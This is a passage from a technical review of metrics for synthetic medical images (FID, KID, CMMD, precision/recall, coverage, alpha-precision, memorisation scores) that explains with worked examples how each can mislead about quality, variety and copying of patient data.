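*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) reports every FID beside two baselines. One compares two batches of real images from the same class, and the other compares healthy images with diseased ones. The second helps show how large a difference disease makes. But a generated set can be as far from the healthy images as the real diseased images are and still be far from the diseased images. Showing that generated images resemble real disease therefore requires comparing them directly with real diseased images.

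A baseline can also come from a second collection of real images. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) used two collections of real chest CT scans, with 38,000 slices from each. The researchers tested whether the distance from synthetic to real slices was larger than the distance between the two real collections. They measured the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the slices and recalculating both distances, using the same resampled reference set for both so that random changes in it would not favour one side. However, two collections can differ in their scanners and patients, so this baseline is usually easier to reach than one from two halves of the same collection. Slices from the same scan also resemble one another, so 38,000 slices contain much less information than scans of 38,000 patients would.

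### Preprocessing

Inception accepts only one image size, so a program has to shrink a 512 by 512 radiograph before extracting features. Some software skips pixels to do this, which can create jagged edges and false patterns called aliasing. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) warns that inconsistent resizing can lead to vastly different FID scores, and describes a standard program, clean-fid, that developers can use to avoid this inconsistency.

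File compression also affects the FID. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) describes a generator trained on photographs saved in JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to save space. Its FID was 4.00. When the researchers compressed its output as well, the FID improved to 3.48, although the generator was unchanged and the images had lost information. Compression probably gave the generated images the same traces as the real ones.

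For CT, researchers must also choose which range of pixel values to convert into the range that Inception expects. CT pixel values are in Hounsfield units, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. The chest CT study converted the range from −1,000 to 3,000. Fat, muscle and most organs lie within about 200 units of each other, so they occupy only 5% of that range. A narrower range would give the network much more contrast in soft tissue and produce a different FID from the same scans. Two published FIDs are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same reference images, number of images, feature extractor and processing.

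### Maximum mean discrepancy

Another way to compare two sets is to ask whether images are more similar to others in their own set than to images in the other set. This is the idea behind maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, which is a formula that takes the features of two images and returns a number for how similar they are. A program averages this number over pairs of real images, pairs of generated images, and mixed pairs with one of each:

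MMD² = (real–real average) + (generated–generated average) − 2 × (real–generated average)

If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages should be equal and the result should be zero. If the sets differ in a way the kernel can detect, the mixed pairs will be less similar and the result will be positive.

*Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which applies this idea to Inception features with the kernel

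k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

Here x·y means multiplying the two images' values for each feature and adding up the products, and d is the number of features. With one feature, expanding the cube shows that KID equals three times the squared difference in the means, plus three times the squared difference in the average squares, plus the squared difference in the average cubes. In the earlier example, with bell-shaped distributions, the means are 0 and 0.5, the average squares are 1 and 0.5, and the average cubes are 0 and 0.5. KID is therefore 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.75. The FID for the same example was 0.5, so KID and FID values can't be compared directly.

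KID avoids two weaknesses of FID. It does not assume that the features are Gaussian, and its cubic term detects skewness, or lopsidedness, in their distribution. It is also unbiased, because it leaves out pairs that match an image with itself. Its estimates can therefore fall above or below the correct value, and *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) notes that they can even be slightly negative. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, KID was already close to zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still large.

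Unlike FID∞, KID also avoids bias from a small set of real images, which makes it better suited to the hospital's 100 pneumothorax cases. But an unbiased estimate can still be very noisy, and Chong and Forsyth suggest that few researchers had adopted KID because of its relatively high variance. Developers should report this uncertainty, for example by showing how much the result changes when they resample the patients. The 100 patients also may not represent everyone with a collapsed lung.

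KID still uses Inception features, so resizing or compressing the images can change the score. It also misses some differences between distributions. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* points out that a cubic kernel compares averages of products of at most three feature values, so sets that differ only in averages of larger products can score zero.

### CMMD

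A Gaussian kernel removes that last limit. It is

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² )

which equals 1 when two images have identical features and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The width σ controls how quickly it falls. Nishankar and colleagues explain that, with this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical.

Jayasumana (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, combined a Gaussian kernel with features from CLIP to make a score called CMMD. CLIP is a network trained on 400 million images to match pictures with their captions (*Tortoise and Hare Guidance*, 2025). Like KID, CMMD is unbiased and does not assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Jayasumana reports that CMMD was more reliable than FID, which contradicted human raters, missed gradual improvements in text-to-image generators and gave inconsistent results for different sample sizes.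 This is good evidence for preferring CMMD for general pictures, but it does not establish whether CLIP's features capture what matters on a radiograph or whether a network trained on medical images would do better.

CMMD also requires choosing a kernel width, σ. If σ is very large, all images count as similar, and if it is very small, no two do, so a limited sample may fail to reveal a real difference at either extreme. Nishankar and colleagues reduce this problem in their own Gaussian-kernel score by averaging over several widths, set from the typical distance between images.

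### What a low distance establishes

If the FID is close to a suitable real-to-real baseline, the generated and real sets have similar means and covariances in Inception's features. A low KID suggests that the moments of these features are similar up to the third order, and a low CMMD suggests that the overall distributions of CLIP features are similar. None of these results shows that a particular image is correct.

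A rare disease can have almost no effect on the average. Suppose 100 of 10,000 radiographs show a pneumothorax, and one feature has a mean of 2 in those and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A generator that reproduces the other 9,900 radiographs perfectly but never produces one with a pneumothorax will get both the overall mean and the overall standard deviation wrong by about 0.02. That adds only about 0.0008 to the FID, even though the hospital wanted the generator for the missing cases.

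The calculation also ignores labels. If the generator labeled every pneumothorax image "healthy" and every healthy image "pneumothorax", the FID for the full set would not change. Computing the FID separately for each label would help reveal the swap, but would leave only 100 real images for the pneumothorax comparison.

FID is more useful for tracking one generator during training, because developers can keep the reference images, sample size and processing fixed. Heusel and colleagues computed it at regular intervals, every 1,000 updates for one design, and stopped training when the best models' scores stopped falling. For some models, FID started to rise partway through, which showed that further training was making the output worse. Small changes in FID are less reliable because its bias can change as the generator does. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*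 also found that the choice of resizing method can affect which saved version of a model appears best.

KID can serve the same purpose with a statistical test. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, the training program regularly checked whether the generator had improved on its version from 20,000 updates earlier. After three consecutive checks without a clear improvement, it halved the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. The hospital could run similar checks and have a radiologist look at the images whenever the score suddenly gets worse.

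## Can images score well and still be visibly wrong?

Because FID compares only means and covariances, researchers have been able to make images that look like static but score better than real photographs. Ordinary generators fail less severely, reaching an excellent FID while distorting faces. FID can also get worse while individual images get better.

### Different distributions with the same moments

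Suppose a feature equals +1 in half of the generated images and −1 in the other half, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. In the real images, the feature follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with the same mean and variance. The Fréchet distance between the two sets is therefore 0, even though about two thirds of the real values lie between −1 and +1, where there are no generated values. If the feature measured the size of a collapsed lung, the generated images would show only two sizes, while the real ones would range from very small to very large.

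KID also misses this difference because it compares averages only up to the third power. The two sets of images first differ at the fourth power, whose average is 3 for the real images and 1 for the generated ones.

*What FID Hides* proves that for any real distribution whose features vary at all, a different distribution can have an FID of zero. If the real features don't follow a normal distribution, a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance works. If they do, a many-feature version of the ±1 example works. The proof is about features, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone could make images with those features.

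### The Embedded Characteristic Score

Matching the mean and covariance can leave out extreme values, which matters in medicine because the sickest patients often have the most extreme measurements. Tam and Engelhardt (2025), in *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, propose the Embedded Characteristic Score (ECS) to detect such differences:

ECS = (1/pT) Σ | E[exp(iT f(x))] − E[exp(iT f(y))] |

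Here f(x) is the value of one feature in a real image, f(y) is its value in a generated image, and the sum runs over all p features. T is a small positive number and i is the square root of −1. The term exp(iT f) maps each feature value to a point on a circle, at an angle of T times the value. A program averages these points separately for the real and generated images, then measures the gap between the two averages. Every point is equally far from the centre, so a few extreme values can't dominate the result as they would in an average of fourth powers.

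In the ±1 example with T = 1, the two averages are 0.54 and 0.61, so the ECS is about 0.07, but the Fréchet distance is 0. Tam and Engelhardt also compared normal distributions with heavy-tailed ones that had the same mean and covariance. The ECS rose from 0.002 to 0.379 as the tails got heavier, while the Fréchet distance between the true distributions stayed at 0.

They then tested a chest X-ray generator, using anatomical measurements from a segmentation model instead of Inception features. These included the ratio of the left lung to the right and the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. The typical lung ratio was roughly correct, but the synthetic patients varied too little and lacked the extreme values that can accompany pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The generator got both the typical value and the extremes wrong for the cardiothoracic ratio,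 which doctors use to screen for an enlarged heart.

Tam and Engelhardt's histograms are better evidence of missing tails than the ECS itself. When T is small, the ECS is close to the ordinary difference between the means. The radiographs scored 0.021 whether T was 1, 0.5 or 0.1, which suggests that shifted means account for most of the score. (Two samples of real radiographs typically differed by about a fifth as much.)

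ECS also handles one feature at a time, so it misses wrong combinations of features. The generator that failed to make two signs of a pneumothorax appear together had an FID of 0.42, but its ECS would be 0 if each sign had the right distribution. The two scores complement each other, but neither can detect an error that the chosen features don't record.

### Static that outscores photographs

*What FID Hides* also describes an experiment with actual pixels, starting from 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels. A program repeatedly adjusted the pixels to bring the images' Inception mean and covariance closer to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs, without changing Inception itself. The finished images were still unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, while real photographs that were not in the reference set scored 58.6. KID was close to zero for both sets. Repeating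 the experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs gave FIDs of 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real images.

The comparison favours the noise, because the program fitted it to the same photographs that later served as the reference. The held-out photographs' score of 58.6 also comes mostly from the small sample. A fairer test would score the noise against new photographs. The experiment shows that nonsense images can get a good FID, but not that an ordinary generator would produce such images.

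In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a trained ImageNet generator and, without changing it, learned a pattern of noise to add to its images. The noise was clearly visible, yet it improved the FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They call this kind of result "Fréchet hacking".

### ZID and the direction of an error

*What FID Hides* proposes a replacement called ZID, which uses similarities between individual images instead of means and covariances. ZID pools the real and generated images, then adds up the similarities within each set. It measures similarity once by ranking each image's neighbours and twice with Gaussian kernels of different widths. Each measure produces two numbers. The first is a weighted sum of the two sets' totals, which tends to rise when the sets lie in different places. The second is the real set's total minus the generated set's.

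The program then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" and recalculates everything, typically 499 times. If the two sets came from the same distribution, the original labelling should score like any shuffled one. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the original, that score at least as high as the original. The held-out photographs had a ZID score of 0.86 and a p-value of 0.328, so there was no sign of a difference. The noise scored 17.2, higher than all 499 shuffles, but its p-value of 0.002 is only descriptive because a permutation test assumes that nobody fitted one set to the other.

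The sign of the difference also shows whether the generated images vary too little or too much, which FID cannot show. It is negative when they resemble one another more than the real images do, as in mode collapse, and positive when they resemble one another less. For the noise images, the two kernels gave opposite signs, so ZID did not indicate either problem.

ZID was the most consistent method in tests on eight kinds of artificial difference, with 200 images per set. It detected each kind in at least 70% of trials, but other scores did better on some. For example, when two of CIFAR-10's ten classes were removed, FID detected the loss in 93% of trials and ZID in 85%.

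Tam and Engelhardt raise a broader objection to tests like this. Synthetic images always differ somewhat from real ones, so a yes-or-no test of equality will usually find a difference if the sample is large enough. The important question is whether that difference affects a clinically important feature. ZID's score and direction are more informative than its p-value for this purpose, but they can't show whether the difference lies in the lungs or in the background.

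### ImageNet categories in pictures of faces

Some improvements in FID come from matching details that have little to do with image quality. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that Inception calculates its category scores from its 2,048 features in one simple step, so the features mostly record which ImageNet categories an image resembles. ImageNet has no category for people or faces. When the researchers mapped which parts of generated portraits most affected FID, these were usually outside the face, where Inception detected objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

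In one experiment, researchers generated 250,000 portraits with StyleGAN2 and weighted them to make the FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 of the portraits, using the weights as probabilities. The FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, although the generator was the same. Portraits with high and low weights had visible flaws about equally often. The Fréchet distance in CLIP's features, which don't come from ImageNet training, fell only from 2.76 to 2.64. The same method reduced FID by 42% to 72% on pictures of dogs, cats, cars and places, and it lowered KID just as effectively.

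Part of the drop could be a real improvement, since having the right share of seat belts makes the portraits more like the real photographs. But an improvement that cut the FID by two thirds should be obvious in the portraits, and it wasn't. Matching only each portrait's most likely category lowered the FID by about 11%. Most of the further drop came from matching combinations of several likely categories.

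This can also happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a generator trained with the help of a network that had already learned ImageNet's categories. Its FID on portraits was similar to StyleGAN2's, but its faces were more distorted. The distance in CLIP features correctly ranked StyleGAN2 first. Chest radiographs pose the same risk as portraits, because ImageNet has no category for them either.

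Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still find FID useful. Very high values reliably indicate failed training, and improvements from adjusting one model's settings usually correspond to better images. FID can mislead when developers compare different designs or training methods, because one may happen to match the ImageNet categories better.

### Closer to the training set than real photographs

FID has become less informative on ImageNet as generators have improved. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for 50,000 real validation photographs compared with the ImageNet training set. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, which is better than the real photographs. This is possible because the validation photographs differ slightly from the training set, while developers can keep adjusting a generator until its averages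 match the training set's.

Yang and colleagues went further by training generators directly on the Fréchet distance. Estimating the distance takes tens of thousands of images, too many to process at every update, so they kept running averages of the generated images' mean and covariance and used only the latest 1,024 images to decide how to change the generator. The best FID was 0.72, less than half the score of the real photographs.

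Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same category, and asked which looked more faithful. The most popular generator had an FID of 0.77, but participants still preferred the real photographs. The FID between two sets of real images is therefore not a safe target once developers have optimised for the score.

To get a more demanding score, Yang and colleagues calculate a ratio in each of six feature spaces:

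ratio = (Fréchet distance from generated to training images) / (Fréchet distance from validation to training images)

They then average the six ratios. Dividing by the real validation images' distance is necessary because the raw distances have very different scales, such as 56.87 in ConvNeXt's features and 0.04 in MAE's for the validation images. The validation images have a ratio of 1.00 by definition. Yang and colleagues describe a ratio of 2 as twice as far from the training set, but the Fréchet distance is a squared distance, so the images would be about 1.4 times as far away.

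Of the six networks, Inception and ConvNeXt were trained at least partly on image categories, DINOv2 and MAE learned from images without labels, and SigLIP2 and CLIP learned from images with text. The table gives the results for a generator called pMF-H before and after the extra training.

| Images | FID | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
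| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| pMF-H, original | 2.29 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 5.43 | 6.25 | 15.33 | 11.68 | 6.87 |
| Trained on Inception distance | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 10.81 | 10.27 | 4.86 |
| Trained on Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 distances | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.74 | 0.35 | 2.46 | 5.77 | 1.89 |

The average ratio of 1.89 was the best for any ImageNet generator at this image size, and it is consistent with the participants' votes that real photographs are still better. But the ratios vary widely between feature spaces. The last generator beats real photographs in three spaces, yet its ratio is nearly 6 in CLIP's, which its training didn't use. Its MAE ratio fell from 6.25 to 0.35 after training on MAE's distance. A feature space therefore stops being an independent check once developers train on it, as Inception did.

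Comparing several spaces can reveal failures that FID misses. In one stress test, Yang and colleagues deliberately over-trained a generator on Inception-based scores. Its FID was a respectable 2.09, but its images had obvious flaws and unnatural colours, and the average ratio was 50.66. Gao and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they continued training another generator on Inception's distance. Between 50,000 and 75,000 updates, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%.

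Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the average ratio depends on which networks they chose, and they believe that some visible flaws escape all six. The ratio still uses only means and covariances, so it would miss the ±1 example in any of the spaces.

Gao and colleagues add that a fixed group of networks can miss new errors that appear as a generator adapts to those networks. They therefore train another network alongside the generator. This network learns features that maximize the distance between real and generated images, while the generator learns to reduce it. The method lowered the six-space ratio by at least 32% compared with training on fixed networks alone. However, it is mainly a training method. The extra network changes with each generator, so its distances wouldn't provide a common scale for comparing results across papers.

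### When better images get a worse FID

Many diffusion models have a setting called guidance, which controls how strongly the image follows the prompt. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. The program then moves the image further in the direction of the difference, and the guidance scale sets how far. Stronger guidance usually gives clearer images that match the prompt better but vary less.

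Developers who choose the guidance scale with the lowest FID may get worse individual images. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) tested a generator called MeanFlow and found that the scale with the lowest FID reduced PickScore, a prediction of which images people will prefer. Some images in that study had visible distortions in faces and fine detail even though their generators had FIDs as low as 3.85.

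A worse FID isn't necessarily a mistake in these cases, because FID also measures variety. *What FID Hides* reports a test of DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet generator, at guidance scales of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a scale of 8, as many as 89% of the generated images fell within the region of feature space that real photographs occupied, but only 2.5% of the real photographs fell within the generated images' region. FID was lowest at 2 and rose on either side, but it didn't show whether the images varied too much or too little. ZID's direction did, indicating too much variation at 1 and too little at 2, 4 and 8.

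The choice of real images also affects whether FID improves when the generated images do. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate images with between 15 and 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved the images according to ImageReward, another network that predicts human preferences. FID also improved on two sets of faces, but it got worse on three more varied sets (COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet).

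Lee and Pak attribute this to how tightly the real images cluster in feature space. For the face sets, FID closely followed how many generated images fell within the region the real images occupy. For the three varied sets, FID followed how much of the real variety the generated images covered, and that coverage can fall as individual images improve. They found the same dependence on the reference set with KID and DINOv2 features, so replacing Inception doesn't solve the problem. How tightly the images clustered explained about 71% of the difference in FID's trend between sets. But that figure comes from only six sets, and the two face sets are much more tightly clustered than the rest, so the exact relationship is uncertain.

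Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, investigated why FID worsened on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They split the movement that the Fréchet distance measures into 2,048 perpendicular directions. A single direction accounted for 24% of the FID at 50 steps and about two thirds of the rise in FID as the number of steps increased.

To find out what this direction represented, they used CLIP to sort the COCO photographs by 24 visual concepts, such as whether a photograph shows a single clean subject or a cluttered scene. Simplicity of composition best matched the direction in Inception's features. With more steps, Stable Diffusion's images moved further towards simple pictures of one subject, while COCO's photographs are often cluttered. The difference FID detected was real, but it has little to do with whether each picture looks right. The method is less helpful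 when a direction has no clear meaning. The second-largest direction, for example, matched a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, and the match was weaker.

Lee and Pak tested no medical images. Chest radiographs mostly show the same body part from the same angle, so they may behave more like the face sets than like COCO. If so, the FID of a hospital's generated radiographs would mainly reflect how realistic the individual images are, and could improve even if the generator left out some kinds of collapsed lung.

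## Can separate scores detect missing variety and copied patients?

A generator can make poor images or good images of too few kinds, and a single score such as FID can't distinguish between these faults. In the earlier one-feature example, a shifted mean and a halved standard deviation each added 0.25 to the FID, so either fault alone would give the same score.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found two versions of the face generator StyleGAN with almost the same FID. One made high-quality portraits with somewhat limited variety, while nearly all of the other's portraits were visibly broken. FID can also be low simply because the real images are alike, as chest radiographs are. BigGAN, an ImageNet generator, had a good FID for lemons and broccoli but missed much of their variety.

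### Precision and recall

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measure quality and variety separately. They draw a sphere around each real image's point in feature space, just large enough to reach that point's kth nearest real neighbour (they use k = 3). Together, the spheres approximate the region that real images occupy. Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside at least one sphere.

Recall swaps the roles of the real and generated sets. The program draws a sphere around each generated point, reaching that point's kth nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real points that fall inside at least one sphere.

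Outliers can distort both scores, because a point far from its neighbours gets a very large sphere. The table shows this for five real and five generated points on a line, with k = 2. It also includes density and coverage, two scores designed to reduce the problem.

| Real points | Generated points | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9, 12, 14 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
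| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 7, 8, 9, 12, 14 | 100% | 20% | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | −6, 7, 8, 9, 12 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

In the top row, the two sets are completely separate and every score is zero. Moving one real point from 4 to 10 raises precision to 100%. The sphere around 10 extends to its second-nearest real neighbour, 2, so it runs from 2 to 18 and contains every generated point. If the generated point at 14 moves to −6 instead, recall rises to 100%. The sphere around −6 has a radius of 14 and contains every real point, although every generated point is at least 3 away from every real one.

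### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed density and coverage, which both use only the spheres around real points. With N real images and M generated ones,

density = (1/kM) × Σ (number of real spheres containing generated image j)

coverage = (number of real spheres containing at least one generated image) / N

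where the sum runs over the generated images. Density therefore gives more credit for landing where many real images cluster. In the second row of the table, each generated point lies inside only one sphere, so density is 0.5, compared with an expected value of 1 for two sets from the same source. Coverage ignores the generated outlier in the third row, because that point has no sphere of its own.

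The improvement also appears in photographs. When Naeem and colleagues added StyleGAN's most distorted images to its better ones, recall rose by more than 11% for celebrity faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. To test missing variety, they gradually replaced handwritten digits from one to nine with zeros. Coverage fell steadily, but recall barely changed until more than 90% of the images were zeros.

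Density has no upper limit, which makes it hard to interpret. If the real points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a generator produces only the value 1.5, its density is 1.5, higher than the expected score of a perfect generator.

Coverage depends on how many images the developer generates. Naeem and colleagues show that, for a perfect generator, its expected value is

1 − [(N−1)(N−2)…(N−k)] / [(M+N−1)(M+N−2)…(M+N−k)]

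For the hospital's 100 real images of collapsed lungs and k = 5, this gives 61% with 20 generated images, 97% with 100, and almost exactly 100% with 5,000. A generator could therefore reach about 97% coverage with 5,000 images even if 98% of them were static, because the other 100 would be good. The hospital should report density or precision alongside coverage and generate as many images as it has real ones.

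### Alpha-precision and beta-recall

Precision and recall mostly ignore how common each kind of image is. A generator that makes mostly rare cases can score perfectly on both if it also makes a few of everything else. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with two curves.

For any fraction α, they define the α-support as the smallest region of feature space that contains a fraction α of the real images. The most typical 10% of real images lie in the 0.1-support, for example. Alpha-precision, P(α), is the share of generated images inside that region. Beta-recall, R(β), is the share of real images inside the region that holds the most typical fraction β of generated images. If the two distributions match, P(α) = α and R(β) = β everywhere. Alaa and colleagues summarise the first curve as

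integrated α-precision = 1 − 2 ∫ |P(α) − α| dα

with α running from 0 to 1, and summarise beta-recall in the same way. A generator that makes only the single most typical radiograph has P(α) = 1 for every α above zero. Its ordinary precision is 100%, but the integral is ½ and its integrated α-precision is 0.

To estimate the supports, Alaa and colleagues train a network that packs the real data into a ball, with typical cases near the centre. The α-support is the smaller ball around the same centre that holds a fraction α of the data. Estimated α-precision therefore depends only on how far generated images are from the centre. They could all lie on one side of the ball and still get a perfect α-precision curve, so developers need β-recall as well.

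The evidence comes mainly from patient records. Alaa and colleagues made four synthetic versions of a Brazilian COVID-19 database, each with a different generator, and trained a model on each to predict deaths. The model trained on the version with the best integrated α-precision had an AUC of 0.79 on real patients, compared with 0.55 for the model trained on the version with the best ordinary precision. These results support α-precision as a promising alternative, but they cover only four generators and one database and don't establish that it works better for images.

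*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that ordinary precision, recall and coverage can be expressed as the end points of precision–recall curves. Two generators with the same end points can still differ elsewhere on their curves.

### Simple tests that the scores fail

Researchers usually introduce a new score by showing that it fixes a fault in an older one. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested whether the fixes created other faults. They ran six fidelity scores and six variety scores on artificial data where they knew roughly what the results should be, using 14 checks of whether a score measured what it was meant to. No fidelity score passed more than nine checks, and no variety score passed more than seven.

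Two failures matter particularly for medicine. All six variety scores failed a check in which the real data formed two separate clusters and the synthetic data formed one wide cluster spanning both. All 12 scores failed another check, in which the real and synthetic data differed greatly in one feature but matched in many others. Räisä and colleagues suggest that most of the scores failed this second check because they rely on straight-line distance, in which the matching features outweigh the one that differs. For two random images with 2,048 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance averages 4,096. Changing one feature by five standard deviations adds only 25. If a small lesion affects only a few features, its absence could be just as hard to detect.

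Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the scores can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. For example, an integrated α-precision of about 0.5 was the best any synthetic data could achieve in 64 dimensions, but it indicated bad data in fewer dimensions. Many scores also kept changing with dataset size, even at around 10,000 points.

Räisä and colleagues defend using such simple data on the grounds that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones, such as real images. That is a good reason for caution, but the number of failed checks doesn't show how often a score would mislead a hospital. They accept that an imperfect score can be useful, depending on the purpose. They advise developers worried about missing kinds of image to prefer ordinary precision or the probabilistic versions of precision and recall, which replace the hard edge of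 each sphere with a probability. They advise those worried about outliers to avoid ordinary precision and recall. No score passes every relevant check for a hospital worried about both problems.

### Why copying scores so well

A generator could return the hospital's 100 training images of collapsed lungs unchanged. If those same images were the reference set, its output would have a precision, recall and coverage of 100% and an FID of 0. Even if the reference set came from different patients, its output would match the real-to-real baseline.

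In a 2020 competition to create synthetic intensive-care records, the organisers judged 16 entries by training prediction models on them. The winner had simply added random noise to the real records. Alaa and colleagues later found that the winning entry had competitive precision and recall but was one of the least authentic.

Authenticity, their score for detecting copies, is the share of generated images that a program doesn't count as copies. For each generated image, the program finds the nearest training image. It counts the generated image as a copy if it is closer to that training image than any other training image is. *You Don't Have to Be Perfect to Be Amazing* (Xing, Felder and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same rule to score the privacy of synthetic chest radiographs.

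This rule flags too many images. If the five real points in the second row of the table were the training data, it would flag all five generated points as copies of the outlier at 10, since each is closer to 10 than 3 is. It would also flag many new patients, because their scans should be about as close to the training scans as the training scans are to one another. For a large sample of points spread evenly along a line, the rule would flag two thirds of new points. As the number of features grows, that proportion falls towards one half, but no lower. Alaa and colleagues interpret an authenticity of 0.4 to mean that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed. But real scans of new patients might score only about 0.5, so authenticity needs a real-to-real baseline, as FID does.

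### M3-Score

M3-Score, which Nishankar and colleagues developed for CT and MRI, gives separate scores for fidelity, memorisation and coverage. It uses features from three depths of RadioDINO-s16, a network trained without labels on about 1.35 million medical images.

1. Fidelity is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) between the real and generated features in the last of the network's 12 layers. Lower is closer.
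2. Memorisation is the share of generated images that are closer to a real image than a set threshold, using the ninth layer. The threshold is the median distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour.
3. Coverage follows the definition of Naeem and colleagues, with k = 5 and features from the fourth layer.

The researchers used brain MRI from BraTS 2021, a public collection of scans from 1,251 patients with brain tumours. They compared a reference set of 500 slices, each from a different patient, with five other sets of 500 images.

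| Images compared with the reference set | Fidelity (MMD²) | Memorisation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real brain MRI from other patients | 0 | 0.478 | 97.0% |
| Brain MRI from a diffusion model trained on BraTS | 0.073 | 0.010 | 38.4% |
| Brain MRI from a weaker diffusion model | 0.216 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Synthetic chest CT | 0.398 | 0 | 0% |
| Synthetic photographs of the retina | 0.459 | 0 | 0% |

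Among the generated sets, the one from the diffusion model trained on BraTS was the closest in fidelity, but it covered only 38% of the real images. A developer who saw only the fidelity score would not have known how much of the real variety was missing. The paper's abstract attributes the 0.073 and the 38% to real images from other patients, but its results section and tables attribute them to the diffusion model.

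The weaker model's scores are harder to interpret because its images imitate a different type of MRI scan from those in the reference set. All the scores also depend on RadioDINO's features, and researchers disagree about whether medically trained networks are better for evaluating medical images.

The memorisation rate is easy to misread. New real patients scored 0.478, close to the 0.5 expected from a threshold set at the median. The diffusion model's 0.010 therefore indicates both that few of its images were near-copies of the reference slices and that its images were unusually far from the real ones. The reference set contained only 500 of the model's 38,781 training slices. If the model had copied the other slices exactly, it would have scored about the same as new real patients. Developers therefore have to search the whole training set to find copies.

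Nishankar and colleagues tested the memorisation rate by replacing some of the diffusion model's images with slightly altered copies of real ones. When half were copies, the rate was 0.506, so the measure detected them well. But copying can also improve the fidelity and coverage scores. In the same test, the fidelity distance fell from 0.073 to 0.017 and coverage rose from 38% to 98%. Replacing just one image in ten with a copy raised coverage to 67%.

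They also compared coverage with recall by deleting up to 80% of the generated images. Recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308, while coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152. Recall rose because the remaining generated images were further from their neighbours, which enlarged the spheres used to calculate it. Coverage avoids this because its spheres surround the real images. The researchers call the test "mode dropping", but they deleted images at random, not by kind, so the result shows that recall reacts badly to a smaller sample. The digit experiment by Naeem and colleagues is better evidence about whether the scores detect missing kinds.

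M3-Score's fidelity measure is also fairly stable across sample sizes. Its average stayed between 0.072 and 0.075 for samples of 25 to 500 images, while FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3. At 100 images, however, repeated M3 estimates varied by 6.7%, compared with 3.6% for FID. Nishankar and colleagues recommend 500 images and acknowledge they haven't tested whether M3-Score detects hallucinated or missing lesions.

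### What counts as a copy?

Besides exact duplicates, which are easy to recognise, generators produce copies that are rotated, blurred or slightly changed. In *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) call a medical image memorised if it closely reproduces a training image apart from small shifts, rotations, noise or changes in intensity. They are concerned with whether someone could still recognise the patient's anatomy.

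The threshold for counting an image as a copy can determine the result. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10 photographs and generated 500 images from each. They counted an image as a copy if its distance from a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. A model trained on 100 photographs produced 483 copies. The number fell to 401 with 200 photographs, 103 with 500, and 2 with 1,000. Tripling the training time for 1,000 photographs raised the number from 2 to 24.

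Majhi and Bagchi then tested several detection methods on 24 generators that copied almost nothing. One common method, the data-copying test, checks whether generated images are closer to the training images than new real images are. It wrongly indicated copying in 10 of the 24 generators. When a generator makes mostly typical images, they can be close to the training images without being copies, because typical images are close to many real ones.

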